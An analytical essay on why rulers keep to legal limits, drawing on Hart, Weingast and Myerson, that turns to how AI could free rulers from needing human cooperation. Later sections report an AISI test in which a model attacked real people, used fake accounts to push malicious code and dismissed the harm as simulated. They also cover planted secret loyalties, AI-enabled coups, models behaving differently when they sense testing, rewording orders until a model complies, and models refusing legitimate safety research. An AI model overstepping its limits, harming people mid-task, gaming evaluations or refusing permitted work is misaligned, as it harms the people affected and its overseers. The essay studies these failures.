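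In 1832, the English jurist John Austin defined laws as a sovereign's commands, backed by threats. A sovereign is a person or body that most people habitually obey and that habitually obeys nobody. By this definition, law cannot bind the sovereign, because nobody can threaten him. Weingast has citizens jointly threaten the ruler, but he keeps Austin's idea that a limit works through the consequences of breaking it.

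Hart (1961), in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, tests Austin's theory on a gunman who tells a man to hand over his money or be shot. The man is obliged to pay because he expects to be shot if he doesn't, but nobody would say that he has an obligation to pay. Conversely, a conscript who has bribed the police and the court has nothing to fear from staying at home, but he still has an obligation to report for service. If having an obligation meant being likely to suffer for disobedience, saying this about him would be a contradiction, and it plainly isn't. By the same reasoning, a king who has bought every general in the country can still have a duty not to seize his subjects' property.

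So far this is a point about what words mean, and a king may ignore a duty he has. Hart's next example is closer to behaviour. Someone who has watched a busy street for long enough can predict that traffic will stop when the light turns red, just as they might predict rain from clouds. But the drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop, and they have reason to be angry at a driver who goes through it. Hart calls the drivers' attitude the internal point of view. A person who cares about a rule only because of the penalty takes the external point of view.

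Shapiro (2006), in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, describes this attitude as a disposition to follow a rule, to criticise people who break it, and to regard that criticism as justified. It need not involve moral belief. Judges can accept the law in this sense for their salaries, and others may do so out of habit or long-term self-interest.

This makes Hart's view easier to defend but harder to tell apart from Weingast's. A ruler who keeps to the constitution as a fixed policy, because he thinks doing so will benefit him over his lifetime, accepts it in Hart's sense. The two accounts clearly disagree only about a ruler who knows that breaking the law on this occasion would leave him better off. If he still obeys it, fear of a penalty cannot be the reason.

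### Limits that do not threaten anyone

In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart sets two minimum conditions for a legal system. Citizens must generally obey the law, whether from fear or any other motive. Officials must jointly accept the basic rules that settle what counts as law, such as the English rule that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. If each judge followed that rule himself but saw nothing wrong when a colleague ignored it, courts would soon give people contradictory orders.

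These basic rules can limit a ruler without punishing him. A legislature that skips the required procedure fails to make a law, but it commits no offence. Suppose a king decrees a wool tax in a country where only parliament can impose taxes. If judges and tax collectors accept that rule, merchants don't owe the tax, courts won't order them to pay it, and nobody has to challenge the king. Much of constitutional law works this way, and a theory limited to penalties leaves it out.

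Hart also argues, in *Laws and Morals*, that coercion itself depends on acceptance. Unlike a gunman, a ruler needs guards to carry out his threats. He cannot post a second guard behind each of them, so some people must cooperate voluntarily before he can force anyone else.

Supporters of the sanction view can reasonably reply that guards and judges may obey for the same reason as Myerson's islanders, who obey their leader because each expects the others to. If only one judge enforced the king's wool tax, higher courts might overturn his rulings and his colleagues might shun him. Hart's argument therefore shows that a ruler depends on something besides his own force, but it could be a shared expectation of obedience rather than a shared sense of duty.

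### Authority and fair treatment

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz built on Hart's work by describing more exactly what it means to treat a rule as binding. Suppose two business partners ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute. Once she has ruled, neither partner is supposed to weigh the original arguments again, because her ruling was meant to replace them. Raz thinks an authority is legitimate over people if following its directives helps them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than judging each case for themselves would.

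A ruler who treated a constitution like this would not compare the 12 he could get by robbing both groups with the 6 he gets by obeying the law, because the rule would have removed robbery from his options. Believing he has a moral duty to obey the law can restrain him even if he has no such duty. Whether anyone does have one is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* describes a long dispute over whether such a duty requires something like consent, or whether the value of a just and effective legal system is enough.

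The best-known evidence that such beliefs affect behaviour comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as speeding and shoplifting laws, how likely they thought the police were to catch them, and how far they felt they ought to obey. People who saw the authorities as legitimate reported breaking the law less, even after Tyler allowed for their fear of getting caught. Their view of the authorities depended more on whether they thought the police and courts had treated them fairly than on whether they got the outcome they wanted.

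Tyler's data are people's own reports of minor offences, and people may think well of the police because they rarely break the law, rather than the reverse. His subjects also lived under an authority that could treat them well or badly. A ruler has no such authority above him, so even if fair treatment leads citizens to obey the law, something else would have to explain why a ruler obeys it.

### Where the attitude comes from

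Hadfield and Weingast's main complaint is that most writing on law assumes either a government strong enough to punish people or people who already have a taste for fairness or for obeying rules that count as legal. The second assumption does not explain why that attitude is common in one country and rare in another, or what would make it last. They include Raz in this criticism because he gives no account of why people are willing to obey. A government trying to establish the rule of law learns little from being told to promote respect for it.

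The complaint is fair, but it also applies to Weingast's own model, which does not explain where citizens' expectations of each other come from. A supporter of the acceptance account could say that citizens expect each other to defend the law because they know many others believe in it.

Baurmann (2009), in *The Internal Point of View as a Rational Choice?*, sees Hart's claim as a serious challenge for any theory of social order and asks whether a self-interested person could have reason to adopt the attitude of acceptance. Myerson's orchard example suggests one such reason. A ruler who keeps his word can promise the planter 15, which more than covers her cost of 10, and keep the other 15 of the fruit's value, while a ruler known to steal gets nothing. A ruler can therefore gain by accepting the rule, provided that others can see that he does.

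But a thief who passes for an honest ruler gets the full 30. The planter gains 5 from an honest ruler and loses 10 to a thief, so she plants only if she thinks the ruler is at least two-thirds likely to be honest. If she can't tell the two apart, a ruler gains more by pretending to accept the law than by accepting it.

Rulers may also come to accept a limit that they first obeyed out of fear. Bradley and Morrison (2013), in *Presidential Power, Historical Practice, and Legal Constraint*, suggest that people who follow a practice to avoid penalties may come to see it as right through habit. They call this "the normative power of the actual", a phrase from the German jurist Georg Jellinek. If they are right, kings who feared Parliament could be succeeded by kings who thought it improper to tax without its consent. The sanction account would then explain how the limit began, and the acceptance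 account would explain why it lasted after the threat had gone.

### Schauer on force and McAdams on coordination

In *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, Rasmusen (2015) reviews two books published that year that question Hart from different directions. He notes that nobody believes penalties motivate all compliance, and that they may not even be the usual motive. It is harder to determine how much of the remaining compliance is due to the law.

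Frederick Schauer's *The Force of Law* argues that philosophers since Hart have paid too little attention to coercion. Hart described a "puzzled man" who will do what the law requires if someone tells him what it is. Schauer doubts that many such people exist. Suppose 95 people in 100 never steal. Perhaps 80 of them wouldn't steal even if it were legal, 12 are afraid of prison, and only 3 hold back because the law says so. The 95 per cent compliance rate is then no evidence of respect for law as such. To find that respect, one has to look at whether people obey when the law requires something they would not otherwise do and they have no penalty to fear.

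Richard McAdams, in *The Expressive Powers of Law*, develops a third possibility, that law coordinates people. When the traffic lights fail at a busy crossroads, a bystander can step into the road and direct the cars. She has no authority and cannot fine anyone, but drivers follow her signals because each expects the others to, and none of them wants a crash. McAdams and Janice Nadler tested this idea in 2005 with a game in which two players did badly if both insisted on getting their way. A message indicating which player should give way influenced their choices, even when it came from a spinner.

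McAdams's theory supports Weingast's claim that a public rule can work as a focal point even if nobody respects it. But a signal works for drivers at a crossroads because they all want to avoid the same accident. It doesn't give a merchant a reason to join other citizens against the ruler if the ruler is paying him to stay at home.

### Whether the threat needs people who believe in it

When the ruler robs both groups, the sanction account does not require acceptance of the law. A limit that both groups can recognise is enough for them to coordinate to punish the ruler, even if they have no respect for the law.

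Divide and rule is different. In a single round, selfish merchants always take the bribe. Suppose instead that the merchants might care enough about the law to give up 2 to uphold it, and that neither the landowners nor the ruler can be sure whether they do. With the usual payoffs, the landowners will challenge the ruler if they think there is at least a 1/6 chance that the merchants care this much, and the ruler will hold back if the chance is more than 1/4. There must also be more than a 1/4 chance that the landowners care this much, or he will rob the merchants instead. If both conditions hold, even a ruler with no respect for the law will obey it, because there is a modest chance that his subjects respect it.

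In this equilibrium, the citizens accept the law and the ruler only fears them. Hart describes the opposite arrangement, in which officials accept the law and citizens merely obey. He calls such a society "deplorably sheeplike" and warns that the sheep might end in the slaughterhouse, though he sees no reason to deny that it has a legal system. The citizens' acceptance of the law may protect them from a ruler more than his own acceptance would.

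This also helps to explain why anyone challenges a ruler when they stand to lose by it. In Cason and Mui's experiments, some beneficiaries resisted even though it reduced their earnings. They had no law to believe in, but they acted for some reason other than money.

The sanction account also doesn't explain why a judge would be neutral. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the two buyers need a neutral judge to classify deliveries, but only they and the seller are players with motives. A judge who sees the rules as binding would be much safer for the buyers than one who merely wants to keep his audience.

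### Who punishes those who fail to punish

If people obey because they fear punishment, someone has to punish, and someone may have to punish those who don't. The merchants, for example, refuse to trade with neighbours who stayed at home during the revolt. A person shunned by everyone loses 2, but if each of the others loses 0.5 by shunning her, a merchant would prefer to keep trading with her and leave the shunning to the rest.

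One rule can end the chain of punishers by covering every link: everyone shuns anyone who stayed at home and anyone who failed to shun when the rule required it. A merchant who expects the others to follow this rule will accept a loss of 0.5 to avoid losing 2, however many links she is from the original offence. Weingast's trigger strategy also ends the chain, because nobody has to force a group to stop helping another that has let it down.

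In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated a norm against cheating. The norm collapsed when players could punish only cheats, but it held in all five of his runs when they could also punish people who let cheats off. José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the simulation in 2005 and found that it could give the opposite result if they ran it for longer or changed some settings slightly.

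Everyone in a real group also has to know who shunned whom and why, which is difficult because there are so many pairs to keep track of. Twenty guild members form 190 pairs, and a thousand merchants form almost half a million.

Nobody shunning anybody is also an equilibrium, but a minority who accept the rule can get the others to march. Suppose some merchants will shun on principle, whatever it costs them. If they shun only people who stayed at home, more than half of the merchants must be principled to get the selfish ones to march, since marching costs 1 and being shunned by half the others costs 1. If they also shun people who fail to shun, slightly more than a quarter is enough. A selfish merchant then loses more than 0.5 by failing to shun, so she joins in, and anyone who stays at home is shunned by the whole group. The selfish merchants act out of fear of being shunned, but here that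 fear depends on a minority who shun on principle.

### What constrains an American president

American legal scholars have debated these motives in the case of the US president. Courts often decline to rule on disputes over war and treaties, so any restraint on him there must come from elsewhere. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that law does little to constrain a modern president and that politics and public opinion constrain him instead. Elsewhere they write that precedents may simply be focal points. Richard Fallon replies that the idea of a president wholly unconstrained by the Constitution is incoherent, because the Constitution creates his office.

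Daryl Levinson's *Parchment and Politics* (2011) takes Weingast's approach and asks what reason powerful politicians have to obey a court. James Madison expected ambition to lead members of Congress to defend its powers against the president, but Levinson and Richard Pildes had already argued that politicians' interests follow their party more closely than their branch of government. In Weingast's game, the president's party would be the group that benefits from the president's transgression and acquiesces in it.

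Schauer raised a different doubt, which threatens both accounts. In *Ambivalence About the Law* (2007), he argued that voters rarely punish officials who break the law for ends that people think good. A later paper extends the argument to the media and other critics. If he is right, citizens use something other than the law as their signal to resist. They react to whether a policy was good, and a ruler can safely break the law if the policy is popular. Schauer relied on examples, and he said in McNeill's *Faculty Q&A* that he had not yet made an extensive and systematic study.

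Illegality might still make failure worse for a president, a possibility that Bradley and Morrison credit to Schauer. Suppose a successful war is worth 10 to him. A failed war is worth −5 if Congress authorised it, and −15 if it was illegal and his opponents can say so. He will fight an authorised war if its chance of success is at least one in three, but an illegal one only if the chance is at least three in five. Voters can therefore deter some illegal wars even if they never punish a successful one.

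Bradley and Morrison count this as a legal constraint even if the president cares only about votes, because the law changes what he does. They also describe constraints that work because officials accept the law. The executive branch employs thousands of lawyers trained to take law seriously. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises on the hardest questions, usually follows its past opinions even when the presidency changes hands. The rest of the executive branch treats the office's advice as binding unless the attorney general or the president overrules it.

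In 2004, these lawyers confronted George W. Bush. The Justice Department's leaders refused to certify a secret warrantless surveillance programme as lawful unless the White House changed it. Bush told the acting attorney general, James Comey, "I decide what the law is for the executive branch." Comey agreed, but said he still could not certify the programme. When the White House threatened to go ahead anyway, Comey and other officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign, and the White House gave way.

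Both accounts explain part of this. Comey and his colleagues seem to have acted on their view of what their jobs required, while Bush had reason to fear the scandal their resignations would have caused. The officials restrained a president who did not share their view of the law. They may also have been thinking of their reputations, as Bradley and Morrison point out, so even their motives are uncertain.

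A president can sometimes choose which lawyers to listen to. In 2011, Barack Obama continued a military operation in Libya past the 60 days that the War Powers Resolution allows without approval from Congress. His administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" under that law. He had rejected the contrary view of senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department, *The New York Times* reported, and none of them resigned over it.

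Even a weak legal argument can later restrain the president who makes it, because opponents can quote it back at him. The political theorist Jon Elster calls this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". A president who defends one bombing campaign by arguing that it involves no ground troops will find it harder to send ground troops under the same law. This works only if some arguments are too poor for a president to use. Bradley and Morrison think this restraint depends on a free press, universities and an organised legal profession, and might have almost no effect in a dictatorship.

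Practice can also loosen the limits. American courts often treat a long-standing presidential practice that Congress knew about as evidence that the practice is lawful. Gerhardt (2025), in *Historical Gloss and the Erosion of Constitutional Safeguards*, agrees that consistent practice may shape how people interpret the Constitution. But a transgression that nobody resists can become a precedent for the next one. This is awkward for both accounts, since officials who sincerely accept the law may be accepting limits that earlier presidents loosened.

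Some limits on presidents hold without any court enforcing them. In 1997, Bill Clinton gave up a plan to update an arms control treaty without the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties need. In 2002, when Bush was vague about how he would conclude a nuclear agreement with Russia, senior senators from both parties insisted that he submit it to them, and he did. This looks like what Weingast hoped for, with both parties defending a rule together. But the Senate approved the agreement by 95 votes to 0, so Bush gave up very little by complying.

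Most such cases are hard to interpret because both accounts predict the same behaviour. In 2011, Congress was slow to raise the legal limit on government borrowing, and some commentators urged Obama to exceed it on his own authority. He didn't. He may have thought it would be illegal or feared the political consequences.

### When the two accounts predict different things

A ruler's respect for the law and his fear of punishment can make up for each other. Suppose breaking the law troubles him as much as a loss of *k*. In the basic game, he then keeps to the limits if the chance of a joint challenge is at least (6 − *k*)/12. That is 50 per cent if *k* is 0, 25 per cent if it is 3, and no threat at all if it is 6. While the chance stays above 50 per cent, all three rulers behave identically. They differ only when the threat weakens:

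| Situation | A ruler who only fears sanctions | A ruler who accepts the law |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will find out | Transgresses in secret | Keeps to the limits in secret too |
| The threat disappears | Transgresses once he notices | Keeps to the limits, at least until the attitude fades |
| He becomes too strong to remove | Keeps only the limits that are useful to him | Keeps to the limits by choice |

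The surveillance programme provides some evidence on the first situation. It began in 2001, and the public learned of it only at the end of 2005. The White House ran it without warrants, as the sanction account would predict, although its lawyers claimed that the president had the power to do this. But the Justice Department's leaders objected while the programme was still secret, when they could have kept quiet with little immediate risk. They may have expected it to leak eventually, but their conduct is easier to explain if they thought the law mattered.

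For the second situation, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared Brazilian mayors who could run for re-election with mayors who could not, using audits of towns that the government had picked by lottery. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), they found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 per cent less, so the threat of losing office had a substantial effect. Mayors in their last term did not steal everything they could, but this restraint is not a measure of their honesty, because they still had courts and auditors to worry about.

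In 2024, the US Supreme Court reduced the threat of punishment by giving former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. A president restrained only by fear of prison should now take more legal risks. But impeachment, elections and court orders remain as constraints. With so few presidents to compare, it will also be hard to separate the ruling's effect from the character of whoever holds the office.

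The third situation matters most to people who live under a ruler, and the evidence on it is mostly anecdotal. In 1783, unpaid officers of the American army talked of defying Congress, which had no other force to protect it. George Washington persuaded them not to, and resigned his command that December. He cared deeply about his reputation, and losing it would have been a kind of sanction, but he seems to have given up power that nobody could have taken from him. People remember the case partly because it was unusual.

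Subjects' acceptance of the law restrains a ruler only by making their threat to remove him credible, so it does not protect them from a ruler they cannot remove. Whether he obeys the law then depends on his own attitude to it, and Hart did not expect that to be enough. He thought law relies on people being roughly equal in strength, so that even the strongest has reason to fear the others and can gain from mutual restraint. He thought sanctions were needed mainly to assure people who obey willingly that others will not exploit them. If some people were vastly more powerful than the rest, sanctions against them would fail, and the weak would have to submit on the best terms they could get. He saw a similar problem between states, where great differences in strength had for centuries confined law to matters that the powerful did not consider vital.

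## Rulers' need for cooperation, and what AI could change

Rulers as strong as the one Hart feared are rare, because rulers depend on other people's work for most of their strength. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and a group of German officers occupied Berlin and drove out the elected government. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike stopped the trains and cut off power. He gave up after four days, although nobody had defeated his soldiers.

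In the basic game, a joint challenge leaves the ruler with a payoff of 0. This represents the harm that soldiers, officials, taxpayers and workers can do to him by withdrawing their help.

### A leader and his captains

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, asks how a leader gets such help. In his main example, whoever rules an island collects 90 a year. A challenger appears about once every five years, and the ruler must then win a battle to stay in power. Both leaders fight with the help of captains. If they have the same number of captains, each is equally likely to win, and a leader with twice as many as his rival wins about 74 per cent of the time.

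Fighting costs a captain 5, and his reward comes only after a victory, as an income for as long as his leader rules. The smallest income that will make him fight is

*c*(*d* + λ)/*p*,

where *c* is the cost of fighting, *d* the yearly discount rate, λ the yearly rate of challenges and *p* the chance of winning. If both sides have 30 captains and the discount rate is 5 per cent, each captain needs 2.5 a year. The leader pays out 75 and keeps 15. Allowing for the battles he may lose, this is worth 100 to him.

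Once he has won, the ruler is tempted to pay nobody. Keeping all 90 a year until the next challenger beats him would be worth 360. Whether he does this depends on how his captains can respond.

An absolute leader deals with each captain separately. A captain he cheats will desert him, but the others do not find out. Cheating is worth at least 360 to him and honesty only 100, so he cheats. Because the captains can foresee this, nobody fights for him.

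Suppose instead that the captains meet regularly at a court, where they hear each other's complaints. Even one man's unexplained absence may warn the rest. If the leader cheats any of them, they all desert him when the next challenger appears. But that may be years away, so cheating is still worth 360. Myerson calls this a weak court. In a strong court, the leader falls as soon as the captains lose confidence in him, so cheating is worth nothing and he pays them.

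With these numbers, an absolute leader can't recruit anyone against rivals who have more than 12 captains. The limit is 16 for a leader with a weak court and 38 for a leader with a strong court. When every contender can have a strong court, each raises 30 captains, and a leader without a strong court gets none. A leader therefore gains by giving his supporters the power to remove him.

The captains also have to expect each other's support. If a leader had only six captains, they would lose so often that even the whole 90 a year would not make fighting worthwhile for them.

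A leader must follow certain rules to keep his captains' trust, and Myerson calls these rules the leader's "personal constitution". They protect the captains but may do nothing for the peasants, because a captain need not care if the leader robs outsiders. They can support a written constitution if the captains would take a breach of it as a sign that the leader might cheat them next. Myerson also thinks guarantees for a ruler's supporters can spread to other people. The English common law began to develop around 1160, when Henry II had to assure former supporters of both sides in a civil war that he would treat them equally. Later, military competition pushed states to give political rights to more people, because they needed the loyalty of larger forces.

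Rulers may have most to fear from the people close to them. Milan Svolik studied 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed about one in ten.

Stalin and Ivan the Terrible are harder for the model to explain, since both terrorised their own courts. Myerson replies that a tyrant can keep his courtiers too suspicious of each other to act together, but that his early supporters would not have helped him if they had foreseen this. Myerson also assumes that every regime eventually faces a challenge it can survive only with its captains' willing effort.

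### Threats that cost too much to carry out

A ruler needs help to punish people as well as to win battles. Ertürk considers what a ruler does after someone has defied his threat. He can punish the offender or do nothing, and he will do nothing if punishing would leave him worse off. Anyone who can foresee this will ignore the threat.

Suppose some landowners refuse to pay a tax. The ruler loses 3 for each one he ignores, partly because others may copy them. Jailing one is easy, but each further arrest is harder as guards and revenue run short, so his loss from jailing *k* landowners is *k*²/2. He will jail five, because he loses 12.5 by jailing them and would lose 15 by ignoring them. He won't jail seven, because he would lose 24.5 instead of 21. A landowner who expects six others to refuse can safely join them, while one who expects to be alone pays the tax.

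Elites can still comply with the ruler's threats against cheats in their own ranks, which keeps those threats easy to carry out. In Ertürk's account, elites can choose which threats to comply with only if the ruler is able to punish some people but not everyone.

### What changes when machines do the work

AI systems already do some of the work of government. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) mentions a Brazilian city that used AI to draft a law in 2023, and American judges who have used it to research and draft opinions. Suppose AI could also do the work of soldiers, guards and tax collectors, and obeyed a human ruler.

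People could then do him less harm by withdrawing their help. In the basic game, he gets 12 by robbing both groups and 6 by ruling lawfully. If AI does a quarter of the work that brings in the 12, he might still have 3 after everyone else has stopped:

| Share of the work AI does | What the ruler keeps after a joint challenge | Chance of a joint challenge that deters him |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/2 |
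| A quarter | 3 | 2/3 |
| A third | 4 | 3/4 |
| Half | 6 | Only certainty |
| More than half | More than 6 | None is high enough |

On these assumptions, he can safely break the law long before he can do without people altogether.

The same thing happens on Myerson's island. Suppose the leader replaces 20 of his 30 captains with machines that fight as well and cost nothing. If the other ten desert him, his chance of winning the next battle falls from 50 to 35 per cent, instead of to zero as it would have before. Paying the ten is worth about 433 to him and cheating them about 501, so the court can no longer restrain him by desertion alone. If the captains can revolt at once, they have a 26 per cent chance against his machines. Cheating them is then worth only about 370, so he still pays. Once he needs only two captains, he does slightly better by cheating them even if they revolt.

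AI could also reduce the number of people who must agree to a plan. Suppose a seizure of power fails if anyone it depends on refuses, and each person is independently 95 per cent likely to go along. If it depends on 100 people, the chance that they all go along is less than 1 per cent. If it depends on five, the chance is 77 per cent. Replacing the other 95 people with a thousand AI agents would not restore the safeguard they provided. Kolt points out that agents built on the same underlying model may behave in highly correlated ways, so if one copy obeys an order, the rest probably will too.

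Finally, the ruler could learn more about who is likely to resist. In Cason and Mui's experiment, beneficiaries challenged the ruler much less often when he could tell who had challenged him. Kolt expects AI agents to make "perfect enforcement" possible, where the authorities detect and punish even the smallest offence. People who wanted to challenge an unjust law might face punishment before they could get it to court. Cheap enforcement would also break the landowners' tax strike. If machines can make any number of arrests at a cost of 1 each, jailing seven landowners costs the ruler 7, while ignoring the strike still costs him 21.

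### Gradual loss and sudden seizure

Two papers from 2025 warn of different consequences of this loss of dependence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and economies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent. A state that taxes AI companies instead of wages, and polices its cities with machines, has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. This can happen without anyone plotting it, because each ministry or company replaces people when AI is cheaper or better, and those that hold back fall behind. Kolt takes up the paper's warning that the legal system could become incomprehensible to humans, leaving them unable to take part in it.

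*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about deliberate seizures of power by a few people. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into systems that the army or government later adopts. A small group with sole access to the most capable systems could use them for planning, hacking or weapons design. Kapp failed because he could not get officials and workers to cooperate, but a modern plotter with enough AI might not need their cooperation.

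Countries with oil offer a partial test of the first argument, because their governments can live off oil revenue rather than their citizens' work. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, reported in 2011 that increases in oil and mineral income did not generally make them more autocratic. Oil states also still need human soldiers and police, so they can't show what would happen in a state that didn't need them.

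Change may also be slow. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations take a long time to adopt new technology, however capable it is. That would give citizens time to pass laws while rulers still needed their cooperation. Slow adoption would hinder a plotter who needs robot soldiers by next year, but it is a weaker reply to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to lose influence gradually anyway.

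A ruler who relies on AI also depends on new people, such as chip suppliers, power station workers and the engineers who run data centres. They are few and hard to replace, so a refusal by any one of them matters more than a refusal by one merchant among many. But a small group is also easier for a ruler to bribe, watch or recruit as accomplices.

A ruler's opponents can use AI too, to expose abuses or organise resistance. How much this helps depends on whether they can get systems as good as his, so Davidson and colleagues want several independent bodies to have access to the most powerful systems.

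### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

One proposed remedy is to build AI systems that refuse some orders, as a conscientious official might. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues warn of "AI henchmen", agents that loyally break the law for whoever controls them. Human henchmen may refuse because they fear prison or think the order is wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to refuse illegal actions no matter who asks, and think the law should impose duties on the agents themselves.

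Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), including Gillian Hadfield, develop this idea into a wider programme called legal alignment in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. An AI system could follow the rules that would bind a human doing the same task, even where the law does not yet apply to machines. It could also use lawyers' methods to interpret unclear instructions. They compare following the law in this way with the duty of company officers to obey the law whatever their employer wants, and argue that legal alignment could make AI harder to use for an unlawful attack on democratic institutions. They present it as a minimum standard to which developers should add others.

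Refusing only unlawful orders would not stop a ruler who controls the legislature, because he can make an order lawful before he gives it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company uses to shape its models' behaviour, tells Claude to judge legitimacy more broadly, by whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. The January 2026 version says that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed "many hands", including those of soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens. Anthropic worries that replacing these people with AI would remove a check, and wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as they might have done, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself.

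This standard covers a tyrant who has rewritten the law, but it is much vaguer than a ban on forced loans. Two copies of Claude might classify the same emergency decree differently, and citizens would struggle to predict what either would do.

A refusal by Claude would also be less likely than a human official's to lead others to resist. James Comey's threat to resign worked partly because other officials were ready to go with him and the public would have noticed. The constitution asks Claude, for now, to rule out unauthorised reporting of wrongdoing to outsiders, because Anthropic doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement enough. So if Claude refuses an order in a private conversation, the ruler may be the only person who knows.

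### Why the remedy relies on training

These proposals rely mainly on acceptance. Kolt considers whether sanctions could work instead, such as shutting down agents that break the law or confiscating their assets. But companies may not want to build agents that can lose them money, and nobody knows whether the prospect of a penalty would deter an AI system. He therefore sees more promise in agents that treat the law as binding, an attitude Hart called the internal point of view. Whether developers can produce that attitude is, he says, an open question. Training might only produce an agent that obeys when someone is checking, or one that keeps to the letter of the law while looking for loopholes.

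Even if training works, whoever controls it can change the result. On Myerson's island, a leader who could freely recruit new captains would have no reason to pay the old ones, so the court has to watch whom he recruits. A ruler who can retrain his AI systems is in a similar position. He can't change the consciences of reluctant conscripts, but with a copy of the model and skilled engineers, he can train the model to stop refusing.

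At present, companies make most of these decisions. Kolt and colleagues object that the public has little say in the rules companies write for their models and often can't see how companies chose those rules. Kolt notes that Anthropic employees and several Claude models helped write Claude's constitution, and that breaking the law is not one of its "hard constraints", the few things Claude must never do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that all AI constitutions could in principle be required to begin with a common section that overrides the rest. Kolt suggests that this section could be the law.

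A legislature would then have to write the requirement, and someone, quite possibly the government it is meant to restrain, would have to enforce it. Kolt and colleagues suggest some checks that outsiders could take part in, including a right to see the rules a model runs on, tests before release and public reports of failures. These would make secret retraining riskier. Like Weingast's public rules, they would help people recognise a breach, but people would still have to act on it.

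### A model that attacked real people

The best recent evidence on whether models act on the limits they recognise comes from an accident in July 2026, during a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but they also had access to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 122 runs with several models, and in ten of them an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs to its model Claude Mythos 5, out of that model's 43, which would leave one in the other models' 79 runs.

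In the worst case, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm. It then replayed the situation in simulations to study why the model did this.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. They found similar results in models from other companies. Anthropic describes the same habit of dismissing evidence that the internet was real in its assessment of several incidents, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

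The tests did not measure whether a model would help with a coup. AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive, Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, and nobody had ordered the attack. A model might be more careful about arresting a parliament than about tricking a programmer. But the result is a serious problem for any plan that relies on a model's stated values, because a model can recognise that an act is wrong when asked and still do it in the middle of a task. A plotter could also exploit the excuse Mythos 5 gave itself, by telling an AI system that the arrests are only an exercise, whereas a soldier at the gates of parliament could see that they were real.

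AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs more often stated that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, good test results are weak evidence of what the models would do in a real emergency.

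A ruler can also keep rewording an unlawful order until an AI model complies. If the model refuses nine times in ten and each attempt is independent, he has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. If he approached 22 generals instead, one of them would probably warn others.

Human officials are unreliable too. Soldiers and police blockaded South Korea's National Assembly, though they did not stop the vote. An AI system might refuse orders more consistently than they did, but it would also have to know which ones to refuse. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to take part in the research at all. A ministry that loses working time to mistaken refusals has a legitimate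 reason to ask for a model that refuses less, but a minister planning a coup could use the same reason as a pretext.

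## Whether a coordinated threat could restrain AI systems

Other people can still arrest a minister who plans a coup with obedient AI systems. Suppose instead that the AI systems hold power themselves. They run the factories, banks and networks, and no human can simply order them to stop. In Weingast's game, they take the ruler's place and might transgress by seizing people's property.

Writers on this problem usually model a capable AI as a player that chooses whatever best serves its goals. This is a strong assumption. Claude Mythos 5 carried out attacks that it recognised as harmful when asked, which is hard to reconcile with settled goals. But a threat can only work on something that weighs consequences, so the assumption is a natural starting point.

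### People alone, and people with AI allies

To deter such an AI, people would have to notice a transgression, agree that it was one, and be able to leave the AI worse off. With the payoffs of the basic game, the ruler holds back if a joint challenge is at least 50 per cent likely. If people always unite against the transgressions they notice, but notice only 40 per cent of them, an AI with the same payoffs would still transgress. A bank's customers would notice an empty account, but they might not notice a pricing program that overcharges each of them slightly.

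People's power to hurt an AI system depends on how strong the system is. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, call a system low-power if people can reliably control it, for instance by switching it off, and high-power if it could reliably overpower humanity. People don't need a new kind of threat against low-power systems, and they have none that would work against high-power ones. Salib and Goldstein therefore write about moderate-power systems, which might win a fight with people but would run a real risk of losing. They expect this range to be wide.

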